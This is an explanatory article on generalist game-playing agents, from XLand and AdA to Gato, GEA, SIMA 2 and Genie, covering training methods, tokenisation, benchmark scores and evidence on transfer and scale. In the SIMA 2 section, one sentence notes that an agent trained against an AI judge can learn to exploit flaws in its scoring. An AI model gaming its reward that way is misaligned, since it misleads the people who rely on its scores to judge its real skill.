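# Generalist game agents from XLand to Gato, SIMA and Genie, and the "game is over" dispute

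## Training one agent on a vast space of games: XLand

Generalist game agents are programs that use a single trained neural network to act in many different games or simulated worlds. The network's internal numbers, called weights, stay the same from one task to the next. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has built several since 2021, hoping that skill at games would lead to general ability. In May 2022, DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas wrote that achieving general intelligence was now a matter of scale, and a public dispute followed.

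Earlier game-playing systems were specialists. AlphaGo beat top professionals at Go and AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, but neither could play anything else. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) points out. Such an agent could fail completely if the goal of a familiar game changed.

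A policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, while imitation learning trains it to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, human or machine. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence using attention, which weighs each element against the others. A token is one discrete unit in such a sequence, such as a piece of text, an image patch or a button press. An agent does a new task zero-shot if it has had no further training on that task, and such further training is called fine-tuning. Transfer means that training on one set of tasks improves performance on another. Researchers usually test for it on held-out tasks, which they have kept out of the training data.

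### Worlds, goals and co-players

XLand, which DeepMind presented in July 2021, generates games set in a simulated 3D space. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players (co-players). The world fixes the terrain, the objects and each player's starting position. Software assembles the terrain from tiles, and a nine-by-nine grid already allows more than 10^16 layouts. Players can pick up objects, and each carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

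The definition includes co-players because they change what a good move is. Suppose an agent and its co-player each has the goal of holding a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player takes the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player attacks on sight, the agent may do better to hide first.

XLand expresses goals in a small formal language. Its basic unit is a predicate, a statement about the current state of the world that is either true or false. Each predicate uses one of four relations: near (within a metre), on, see or hold. XLand has 212 predicates, plus their negations. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. At every timestep, the player receives a reward of 1 if all the predicates in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise.

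Take a goal with two options:

- hold a purple sphere **and** be near a yellow sphere; **or**
- be near a yellow sphere **and** see the opponent **and** the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

Suppose the agent and its opponent are both empty-handed, and the agent is standing beside the yellow sphere, looking at the opponent. The first option fails because its first predicate is false. All three predicates of the second are true, so the reward is 1. If the opponent picks up the yellow sphere, the second option fails too, and the reward drops to 0 until the agent gets the sphere back or picks up a purple one while staying near the yellow. An episode lasts 900 timesteps, or two minutes of play, so the maximum total reward for any task is 900.

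The agent receives a small first-person image, some signals about the object it is holding, and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. Its policy also doesn't receive the reward as an input, so the agent has to infer from the image whether it has succeeded.

Hide and seek takes one line per player in this language. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. With three options of three predicates each, Stooke and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10^37 distinct two-player games. That total includes games that differ only in colour, so swapping purple for yellow throughout a game produces a new one. But the team treated recoloured games as duplicates when it separated test games from training games.

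### The training loop

Training ran on three timescales at once. Reinforcement learning adjusted a single agent's weights on the scale of seconds. The agent's network has a recurrent core that keeps a running summary of past images but has no access to the goal. A goal-attention module combines this summary with the goal and estimates how much reward will follow, both for the whole goal and for each of its options separately.

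The design rests on a simple inequality. For a perfect player, a goal with several options is worth at least as much as the best of them:

V*(goal) ≥ max V*(option i)

When the estimate for one option rises above the estimate for the whole goal, the agent would do better to treat that option as its only goal, and the module shifts the network's internal state accordingly. In one recorded episode, the agent was carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere, rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead.

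Over hours, the system changed which tasks each agent trained on. Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent nothing, because it either always succeeds or never does. Before admitting a task, the system therefore ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that pressed buttons at random. Stooke and colleagues illustrate the three conditions with these thresholds:

- The task is not too easy: the agent scores above 450 in none of its ten episodes.
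- It is not too hard: in all ten, the agent beats the random policy by at least 2.
- Random action does not solve it: the random policy averages less than 5.

For example, a task passes if random play scores 0 and the agent's ten scores all lie between 40 and 300. A single score of 500 would exclude it as too easy, and a single 0 would exclude it as too hard. If random play averaged 6, the third condition would exclude the task regardless of the agent's scores.

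Fixed thresholds would become less useful as agents improved, so the team adjusted them through population-based training. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Periodically, the system looked for an agent that another one matched or beat at every point of comparison. It replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and made small random changes to the copy's settings, for example by multiplying or dividing the learning rate by 1.2.

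The slowest loop took days and produced five generations. Each generation after the first started with distillation, in which a new network learns to match the action probabilities of a teacher, here the best agent from the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, so the opposition got stronger too.

The first two generations trained with an unusual objective called self reward-play. The agent earned reward for making its goal true, then for making it false, then true again, without any reset in between. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't see its reward might already be earning points and risks losing them if it disturbs anything, which discourages it from acting at all. Self reward-play counters this by rewarding change. It produces agents that can reach a rewarding state in many tasks but do not stay in it, so generations three to five went back to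 the ordinary reward.

According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million unique tasks. At the game's normal speed, that much play would take more than 800 years.

### Scores and results

Average reward is a poor measure of performance across these tasks, because the rewards available differ so much. Standing still might earn 900 in one task, while a perfect player might earn only 50 in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided an agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they took from the strongest mixture of agents they had already trained. They then ranked the normalised scores from worst to best. A score of 82% at the 10th percentile means that the agent reached at least 82% of the reference on nine games in ten. One agent counted as better than another only if it was at least as good at every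 percentile up to the median and strictly better at one or more of them, a rule that penalises narrow specialists. They also reported participation, the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward.

The main test paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The co-players included one that never moved, one that moved at random, and agents from earlier stages of the project. No test world or test game appeared in training. The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek, and king of the hill. Many of the 42 were tasks the generator would rarely or never produce.

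After two generations, the best agent had 91% participation but scored only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. The final agent reached 95% participation, 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Its median could exceed 100% because the test's reference scores came from a fixed set of older agents, which the final agent outplayed. It averaged 585 out of 900 on the hand-made tasks.

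Removing parts of the method showed how much each contributed. In a set-up like that of the third generation, dropping population-based training cut the best agent's score at the 10th percentile by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-attention network lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing the task filter had the largest effect, cutting the score by about 65%. Early in training, an agent with neither the filter nor self reward-play learned nothing useful. This suggests that the agents' progress depended mostly on choosing the right tasks at the right moment, and that the size of XLand did little by itself.

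The clearest evidence of transfer comes from fine-tuning. The team trained the finished agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on each of a selection of hand-made tasks. It scored 39% of the maximum of 900 zero-shot and 77% after fine-tuning. A new agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored 9% and earned no reward in most cases.

Participation is a very low bar, since one rewarded timestep out of 900 is enough. The normalised scores compare the agent with other agents from the same project, not with people or with perfect play, so 112% does not mean mastery. Every task, held-out or not, has the same physics, controls and few kinds of object. The goal enters the network as a table of XLand predicates, so the agent can only be given goals that can be written in those predicates. The tests show generalisation to new combinations of familiar parts, but not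 that the agent could cope with a different game engine or an instruction in English.

### Where the agent failed

Stooke and colleagues write that their agent earns reward in every "humanly solvable" evaluation level. By their analysis, the 5% of generated test tasks in which it earned none were impossible. Nearly all of these required the agent to make a co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the object out of reach. But the claim holds only for the generated tasks, since the agent never earned any reward on six of the 42 hand-made ones.

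Some of the failures can be traced to the training data. When a chasm separated the agent from its target, it fell in and stayed there, although building a bridge from nearby objects would have solved the task. No training world had contained a pit without a way out. In a world without the usual ramps, the agent did sometimes build a single ramp. It threw objects about until a slab landed against a ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up. It failed when it needed several ramps in succession. DeepMind concedes that the ramp-building often looks accidental, although it recurs. Random throwing that works once is much less likely to work three times in a row.

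Another task required the agent to lead a co-player onto a certain floor. The co-player followed the agent everywhere, but the agent had no information about this and did not experiment to find out. The task was solvable, because the same agent did it consistently after 30 minutes of fine-tuning.

### AdA: learning within a few attempts

Fine-tuning repairs such a failure by changing the weights. The next version of the project aimed for a similar effect without changing them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) gave their Adaptive Agent, AdA, several tries at the same task and a memory that lasted from one try to the next.

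They first made XLand harder to figure out. XLand 2.0 adds production rules, which make certain objects vanish and others appear when a condition is met. For example, a yellow sphere might turn into a purple cube when it comes near a black cube. The designers could partly or fully hide these rules from the player. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One pair of objects produces the cube and another pair destroys the ingredients, and the agent can only learn which is which by trying.

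Each trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA's memory does not. The memory is a transformer that attends over the recent past, including earlier trials. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input. During training, reinforcement learning adjusted the weights across billions of possible tasks, in episodes of one to six trials, to favour whatever use of memory led to more reward. The weights end up encoding a procedure for learning, in which the agent tries combinations, keeps what earned reward and repeats it faster. At test time the weights are frozen and only the contents of the memory change. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning.

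AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. The comparison with people used 30 hand-made tasks and 100 human players, who first worked through 23 practice tasks. Both AdA and the humans improved from trial to trial, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. These results support the claim of "human-timescale adaptation" on these tasks, but the phrase describes the speed of learning after training, and AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in XLand. The human players also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

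AdA had some of the same limits as its predecessor. People could solve Spacer Tool, in which the player must use one object to push two others together without touching them, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA did complete a fiddly assembly task that the human players could not. Its exploration was also less strategic than it looked. A player with eight tries might accept a low score on the first to gather information, but AdA scored the same on its first trial whether it had one or eight. The team could not tell whether this was a flaw or the best policy for these tasks.

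The experiments on size bear most directly on the later argument about scale. Larger networks and longer memories both helped, particularly when AdA had many trials to learn from. But when the researchers confined training to an empty room, performance began to fall once the transformer passed 42 million parameters (its adjustable weights). With varied terrain, it kept rising to at least 75 million. Enlarging the network kept helping only when there was more to learn, which is one reason the source of tasks matters. DeepMind later used SIMA 2's automatic task setting and Genie's generated worlds to supply them. For a fixed computing budget, the best transformer had about 57 million parameters, far fewer than the 265 million in the largest one the team trained.

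## One network for 604 tasks: Gato

XLand's agents learned by playing, but only inside XLand. In May 2022, ten months after XLand, DeepMind published Gato, which handled a far wider range of tasks and learned them all by imitation rather than practice. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna, Parisotto and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. De Freitas, a senior author, posted his claim about scale within days of its publication.

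Gato works like a language model, which learns to predict the next token in a sequence of text. A recorded game can be a sequence too, if it includes the player's moves. A network that predicts those moves well can play the game.

### Turning games and robots into tokens

Gato needed one format for words, pictures, button presses and motor commands. Reed and colleagues used four rules:

- **Text:** a standard tool splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
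- **Images:** each image becomes a grid of patches, 16 pixels by 16, in reading order. A small network converts each patch directly into a vector (a list of numbers), so patches have no token numbers.
- **Discrete values, such as button presses:** these become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The number 3 can therefore stand for a piece of text or for a button, and the network has to tell which from the context.
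- **Continuous values, such as the torque on a robot's joint:** the software squeezes these into the range from −1 to 1 if necessary, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbers the bins from 32,000 to 33,023. A torque of 0.25 falls into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640.

Each timestep consists of the observation, a separator and then the action. For an episode of T timesteps, the length of the sequence is

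L = T × (k + m + n + 1 + A)

where k is the number of text tokens in each observation, m the number of image patches, n the number of other observed values, and A the number of action tokens. The 1 is the separator.

The appendix to *A Generalist Agent* gives the example of an image of 80 by 64 pixels, which is divided into five by four patches, or 20. In an Atari game with frames of that size, each timestep has 20 patches, one separator and one button press, or 22 tokens. Gato's context window, the amount it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens, enough for 46 complete timesteps. If each action lasts for four frames of a game running at 60 frames a second, as is common in Atari research, 46 timesteps are about three seconds of play. A two-minute boxing match would need almost 40,000 tokens.

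### Learning from recordings

Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters. The team kept it that small so that it could control a real robot in real time. Training minimised this loss over batches of recorded sequences:

Loss(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) × log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

θ is the network's weights, b indexes a sequence in the batch, and l indexes a position in that sequence. p_θ is the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next, based on all the tokens before it. If the recorded player pressed "left" and the network gave "left" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss, compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

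The mask m is 1 for text and recorded actions, and 0 for everything else. In the Atari example, only one token in 22, the button press, counts toward the loss. Gato therefore learned to predict what the expert did on seeing the current frame, not what the next frame would be.

For the simulated tasks, the team mainly recorded expert programs, each of which had learned its task by reinforcement learning. For some environments, it kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato itself did no reinforcement learning, so it had no way to discover a better move than those in its data. Reed and colleagues chose this method for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why such a network couldn't also learn from reward. Although Gato is a single network, someone has to produce a competent player of each task before Gato can learn it.

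### Acting, and the limits of a prompt

When Gato plays, the software converts the latest observation into tokens and adds them to the sequence. The network then produces the action one token at a time (DeepMind, 2022). For a robot arm, it picks the first motor command, adds that to the sequence, picks the second taking the first into account, and so on. The software converts the completed action into a torque or a button press, the environment responds, and the cycle repeats.

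Many tasks look alike at the start. The same simulated arm might have to open a drawer or press a button, and the first observation may not show which. Gato identifies the task from a prompt, usually the opening of a successful demonstration. To train it to do this, the team began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another episode of the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, where the goal is often visible.

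Language models can sometimes pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, and Reed and colleagues hoped that Gato might do the same with demonstrations. But tokenised demonstrations are very long and chip memory was limited, so the context could not hold enough to be informative. Early attempts to prompt Gato in new environments brought no significant gain, so they used fine-tuning to teach it new tasks instead.

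Gato's training may also be part of the explanation, along with the short window. During training, its prompts only identified tasks it was already being trained on. DeepMind's later AdA improved from one attempt to the next with frozen weights, but its training had rewarded it for using its memory that way.

### Scores on the training tasks

The training data covered 596 control tasks and eight vision or language datasets, for a total of 604. Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and put its average on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. For example, if random play earns 100 points and the expert earns 1,100, a score of 600 counts as 50%. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 tasks.

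"A Generalist Agent" reports that Gato passes half the expert's score on 450 out of 604 tasks. The eight vision and language datasets have no expert to compare with, so the denominator should be 596 at most, though the share is about three quarters either way. More importantly, all the tasks come from the training data, so the figure measures how well one network can reproduce many skills at once. The threshold is also lenient.

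Gato's results varied widely between domains. In BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, it scored above 80% on nearly all levels. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, and more than doubled it in 11 of them. Its replies as a chatbot were often superficial or wrong.

Gato stacked objects with a real robot about as well as an earlier system that DeepMind had trained only on stacking. The task was to put a red object on a blue one, using shapes that were not in the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, and the earlier system in 49%.

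The drawback of training one network on many tasks is clearer in Atari. The team trained a second network of the same design and size only on Atari, and it beat the average human in 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the experts that supplied the data were below human level. Gato matched or beat the average human in about half as many games, so training on hundreds of other tasks didn't make up for what it lost on Atari. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. That is plausible, but Atari was only a fraction of Gato's training data, so the gap could also come from too little practice.

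### Does a larger network do better?

To test the effect of size, the team trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the same data. They averaged the scores within each control domain and then across domains. The larger networks scored consistently higher after the same number of training tokens.

This was the most direct support for scale in the Gato work, but it is narrow. The curve has three points, the largest network is only about 15 times the size of the smallest, and the scores come from the training tasks. A network that has to store several hundred skills will naturally store them better if it has more capacity. The main test did not address whether a larger network also does better on tasks it was not trained on.

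In a smaller experiment, the team fine-tuned all three networks to stack unfamiliar shapes in simulation, using varying numbers of demonstrations. The pretraining data already included stacking, so only the shapes were new. The larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, although the middle-sized one got worse after training on a single demonstration.

### Does training on everything help with something new?

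One critic compared Gato to a games console that holds hundreds of separate games. If the comparison is right, learning one task should help little with another. An earlier experiment by Reed and colleagues bears on this. They removed four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuned networks on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The networks differed only in their prior training, which used all the remaining data, data from the same domain as the new task, images and text without any control tasks, or no data at all. Because each variant needed a full training run, the team used the 364-million-parameter model.

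The four tasks gave three different answers:

| Held-out task | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing a pole upright on a moving cart | All the data worked best, followed by same-domain data. Images and text gave no benefit. |
| Assembly: fit parts together with a simulated arm | All the data worked best, by a smaller but consistent margin. Images and text alone did harm. |
| Apple foraging in DM Lab, a first-person 3D world | Same-domain data already came close to the maximum reward, so the rest added nothing visible. Images and text alone helped. |
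| Atari boxing | No benefit. The network with no pretraining seemed to do best. |

Cartpole and assembly are the evidence for transfer across domains. In both, the agent receives numerical measurements instead of images, and data from quite different environments still improved on data from the same one. In DM Lab the reward had almost no room to rise, so the test could not have shown much extra benefit. It makes sense that images and text helped there, since DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural and a network trained to caption photographs can use some of what it learned.

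Pretraining did not help Gato learn the Atari game boxing. Reed and colleagues suggest that its graphics are too unlike the rest of the data for anything to carry over, but the same-domain variant had trained on dozens of other Atari games, and that did not help either. Failing to transfer between Atari games is a serious result for a project that hoped to get general ability out of games, though only one game was held out, so it could also be a quirk of boxing.

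The team also tested whether Gato could learn to stack a blue object on a green one with the real robot. All the stacking in its pretraining data put red on blue. They fine-tuned Gato on 500 recorded demonstrations of the new task, two hours and 45 minutes in all, together with some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

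Pretraining clearly mattered here, but we can't tell from the comparison which part of it helped. Gato had already learned from many thousands of stacking episodes, and swapping the colours changes the task only slightly. In a separate comparison of pretraining data for robot stacking, the team found that data from the same domain worked best. The 60% result is therefore good evidence that a network can reuse a skill in a closely related task, but weak evidence that Atari or captioning data helped Gato to stack.

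### Starting from a pretrained model

Gato started with random weights and learned from text, images and actions together. Most later designs started with a model already trained on large collections of text and images, then trained it to output actions as well. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) attributes this change to the cost of training policies from scratch. The resulting models are called vision-language-action models, and DeepMind's SIMA 2 is one example.

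The Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), from Apple and Georgia Tech, applied this approach to a range of tasks similar to Gato's. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) started with a public model of about 7 billion parameters and trained it to imitate 2.2 million successful episodes from robots, games, navigation and phone apps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in three of the domains, a stage that Gato's training had lacked.

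Their reason was a known weakness of imitation. Experts rarely make mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from one. A small error takes the agent into a situation it hasn't seen, where it makes a larger one. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in those situations. This training raised success at picking up objects in simulated houses from 60.5% to 82.5%, and success at planning household tasks from 15.5% to 50%. But the score on Atari, which was not part of this stage, fell from 40.3 to 32.7.

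Even so, GEA scored slightly higher than Gato on Atari, where Gato had scored 30.9. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, GEA scored 94.7% against Gato's 87%. On BabyAI it scored slightly lower than Gato, 91.1% against 93.2%, but used about a hundredth of the demonstrations. These comparisons are rough because GEA worked from images alone while Gato also received the arm's measured position in Meta-World, and Szot and colleagues could not determine whether Gato's test positions there had appeared in its training.

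GEA also allows a cleaner test of whether training on one domain helps with others. Using a smaller model with 500 million parameters, Szot and colleagues compared training on all the tested domains at once with training on each one separately. They also trained the same architecture on all these domains without the pretrained weights.

| Success or score, % | All domains | One domain | All domains, no pretrained weights |
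|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in a house | 57.0 | 54.5 | 9.0 |
| Table-top robot arm (CALVIN) | 48.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 |
| Procgen video games | 24.5 | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Phone apps | 50.5 | 48.9 | 14.1 |
| BabyAI | 84.7 | 82.1 | 44.4 |

Mixed training scored higher every time, but mostly by very little. Repeating it with different random seeds changed scores by roughly one to three points, as much as most of these gains. Only the table-top arm improved by clearly more than that, and it had other robot-arm data to learn from. The pretrained weights made a far larger difference than the mixture of domains, so most of what GEA carried over to its tasks came from text and images, and comparatively little from other tasks that involve acting.

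Training on pairs of domains had more mixed results. Performance on Procgen and the table-top arm improved a lot when they were paired with other domains, but performance on picking up objects and BabyAI often got worse. Szot and colleagues also say that GEA can't control an arbitrary new body or operate in an arbitrary new environment zero-shot.

More recently, *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing different kinds of training data harmed performance. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on screen control and simulated robot tasks. Simply combining the two kinds of data, rather than training a separate model on each, cut success from 63.4% to 50.5% on the robot tasks and from 73.8% to 64.7% on a demanding test of phone use.

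To find the reason, Yang and colleagues compared how each kind of data changed the weights. The changes were fairly similar in the layers near the input but diverged in the layers near the output. They infer that both kinds of task benefit from understanding images and instructions, but that choosing where to tap and moving a gripper require different changes to the later layers. When they shared the first eight layers and split the rest, success rose to 69.5% on the robot tasks and 77.5% on the phone test, better than the separate models. On an easier phone test, the new system still scored three points below the specialist. It is also less of a generalist than Gato, because it has to be told whether the task involves a screen or a robot so that it can use the right set of layers.

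Another way to avoid the conflict is to give every task the same controls. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) uses keyboard and mouse inputs throughout, and reports that its agent is nearly as general as people new to the games when playing unfamiliar 3D web games.

The closest recent equivalent to Gato's held-out test is in *NitroGen* (2026). Like Gato, NitroGen learns purely by imitation, but it uses 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos covering more than 1,000 games. Software infers the player's inputs from the footage, so nobody has to train an expert for each game first. In the best case, NitroGen's success rate on games outside its training data was 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 76%. Gato's boxing test had not found this kind of benefit from training on other games.

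## Following instructions in video games and generated worlds: SIMA and Genie

XLand's agents could only pursue goals written as formulas, and Gato usually identified its task from part of a demonstration. DeepMind's next game agent, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), took instructions in ordinary English. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in March 2024. SIMA receives the images on the screen and a typed instruction, and it outputs key presses and mouse movements, so in principle it can operate any 3D game that a person can play on a computer.

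Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained SIMA to imitate recordings of people playing in commercial games, such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, and in simpler research simulations. In some sessions one person told another what to do, while in others a person played freely and the team labelled the recording with instructions afterwards. Most tasks, such as "cut the potato" or "go to your ship", were short enough to finish in about ten seconds.

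An agent trained this way can ignore its instruction and do whatever players usually do in that spot. To counter this, the team computed the network's score for each action twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

adjusted score = s(image, instruction) + λ × [s(image, instruction) − s(image)]

Here s is the network's score for an action, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose λ is 1 and the instruction is to jump. Walking forward scores 3 without the instruction and 2.5 with it, while jumping scores 0.5 without it and 2 with it. Walking still scores higher than jumping when the instruction is given, but the correction lowers walking to 2 and raises jumping to 3.5.

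To test transfer, Abi Raad and colleagues trained separate agents on all the environments but one and tested each on the one left out. These zero-shot agents almost always beat an agent that received no instructions, and some matched a specialist trained only on that environment. However, the vision components had already trained on images from some of the left-out environments. They had not trained on images from Goat Simulator 3, and there the zero-shot agent did about as well as the specialist. But the team had relatively little data from that game, so the specialist was a weak baseline. The zero-shot agent was good at skills common to many games, such as walking down a hill, while the specialist was good at actions peculiar to Goat Simulator 3.

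Training on many tasks together helped SIMA more clearly than it had helped Gato, which played Atari worse than a network trained on Atari alone. The main SIMA agent beat specialists trained on a single environment in all seven environments where the team compared them, by an average of 67%. Skills probably carried over more easily in SIMA because its environments were all 3D worlds with the same controls.

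SIMA was still far behind people. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for an agent without language input. The human score was low partly because the judges failed anyone who did something irrelevant before completing the task.

### SIMA 2: a language model that plays

SIMA learned language only from its game recordings, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in them. SIMA 2, the successor DeepMind announced in November 2025, starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family.

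In *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of gameplay and ordinary Gemini training data, which they included to preserve its existing abilities. Most of the gameplay came from people. Human recordings don't show what the player was thinking, so the team added a small set of "bridge" data, for which the larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit the images and actions in good recordings. The resulting agent produces text, and software converts some of it into key presses and mouse movements. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 wrote that this meant the red house and then walked there.

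The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. This stage used only the training environments, and the team kept two games, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, out of all training data.

In the training environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate, on a harder set of tests than SIMA 1 originally faced. It came close to the human players on many kinds of task, though not in combat or gathering resources. However, time limits, some as short as three seconds, lowered the human scores.

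SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both held-out games, Minecraft and ASKA. It completed 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed only two. Minecraft is a lenient test of generalisation because so much material about it is online and Gemini had already learned a good deal about the game. ASKA is the better test because it only came out in early access in June 2024.

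The team also recruited people who played video games but had never tried these two. On their first attempts at a subset of the tasks, they succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. Bolton and colleagues suggest that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a newcomer, but warn against reading much into a direct comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. People also learned the game as they played and stopped being newcomers within two or three tasks, so the test compares SIMA 2 with people before they could use one of their main advantages.

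### What game training added and what it cost

SIMA 2 is a Gemini model, so its success could have come from Gemini rather than from training on games. To check this, the team gave the same kind of tasks to Gemini models without game training. Despite considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks and Pro on 7.0%. As of 2025, training on text and images had not produced an agent that could play these games, which matters for de Freitas's claim about scale. Gemini's knowledge helped SIMA 2 a great deal in unfamiliar games, but only after the agent had learned to act.

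Game training also made the model worse at other things. Bolton and colleagues measured the change on three standard benchmarks, relative to the original Gemini model's score:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning on recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

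These are relative losses, so a model that had scored 60 in mathematics would finish at about 51. The team describes the damage as minor and concludes that a model can gain skill in virtual worlds without losing general intelligence. That is understandable compared with earlier work, since training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. But losing almost a fifth of the science score is a substantial setback for a project that aims at generality. One network can hold both kinds of skill, but so far only with some loss of general ability.

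### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 still needed people to supply recordings and tasks. To reduce that dependence, the team built a loop out of three models. A Gemini model uses the current state of the game to set a task that the agent can probably manage. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rated attempts become training data for the next version of the agent. The task setter can also concentrate on skills where the agent has been scoring badly. XLand's task filter did roughly the same job with fixed rules.

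The team first ran the loop in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, so that only the agent changed. At the start, SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it passed them all and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for several hours.

Those scores came from the same Gemini judge that had supplied the reward. The team had adjusted the judge's rubric to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains against a judge can learn to exploit flaws in its scoring. In a separate, more convincing test, the agent trained on tasks chosen by the task setter, and a person then guided it through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player can learn to build. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, although it had never trained on a human recording of the game.

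The team then ran the same loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model. The agent practised in urban scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and was tested in natural ones, where it might have to find a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The tasks mainly involved navigation, and Gemini again judged the agent's attempts.

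### How Genie learned to make worlds from video

A world model is a network that predicts what an environment will show next, given what has happened and the action taken. Gato never learned to predict the next frame. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the term is loose, and some researchers also use it for models that don't take actions into account.

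Training a world model normally requires recordings that include the player's actions, and most online video doesn't. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way around this. De Freitas was among the paper's authors. They trained on 30,000 hours of online videos of 2D platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. Genie has three parts:

- **The video tokeniser** compresses each frame into tokens. It divides the frame into patches of four pixels by four, and describes each patch with one of 1,024 codes.
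- **The latent action model** works out what the player might have done. One half receives the frames so far and the next frame, and must summarise the change as one of only eight codes. The other half receives the earlier frames and the code, and must reconstruct the next frame from them.
- **The dynamics model** receives the tokens of the earlier frames and the action codes, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. It has about 10 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters.

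The network has only eight codes, too few to describe a whole picture, so it does best by using them for whatever can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is mostly whether the character moved left, moved right or jumped. No one labels the codes, but each kept the same meaning from one scene to the next. To play, a person supplies a starting image and picks a code. The dynamics model generates the next frame, and the person picks again, learning what each code does by trying it.

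Bruce and colleagues measured how much the codes controlled the picture by comparing generated frames with the real one. PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two images match:

control = PSNR(real, generated with inferred actions) − PSNR(real, generated with random actions)

If the codes had no effect, the two terms would be equal and the score would be zero. A 2.5-billion-parameter version scored 1.91. A similar model scored 1.33 when its latent action model used compressed tokens instead of raw pixels, probably because compression removed some information about movement.

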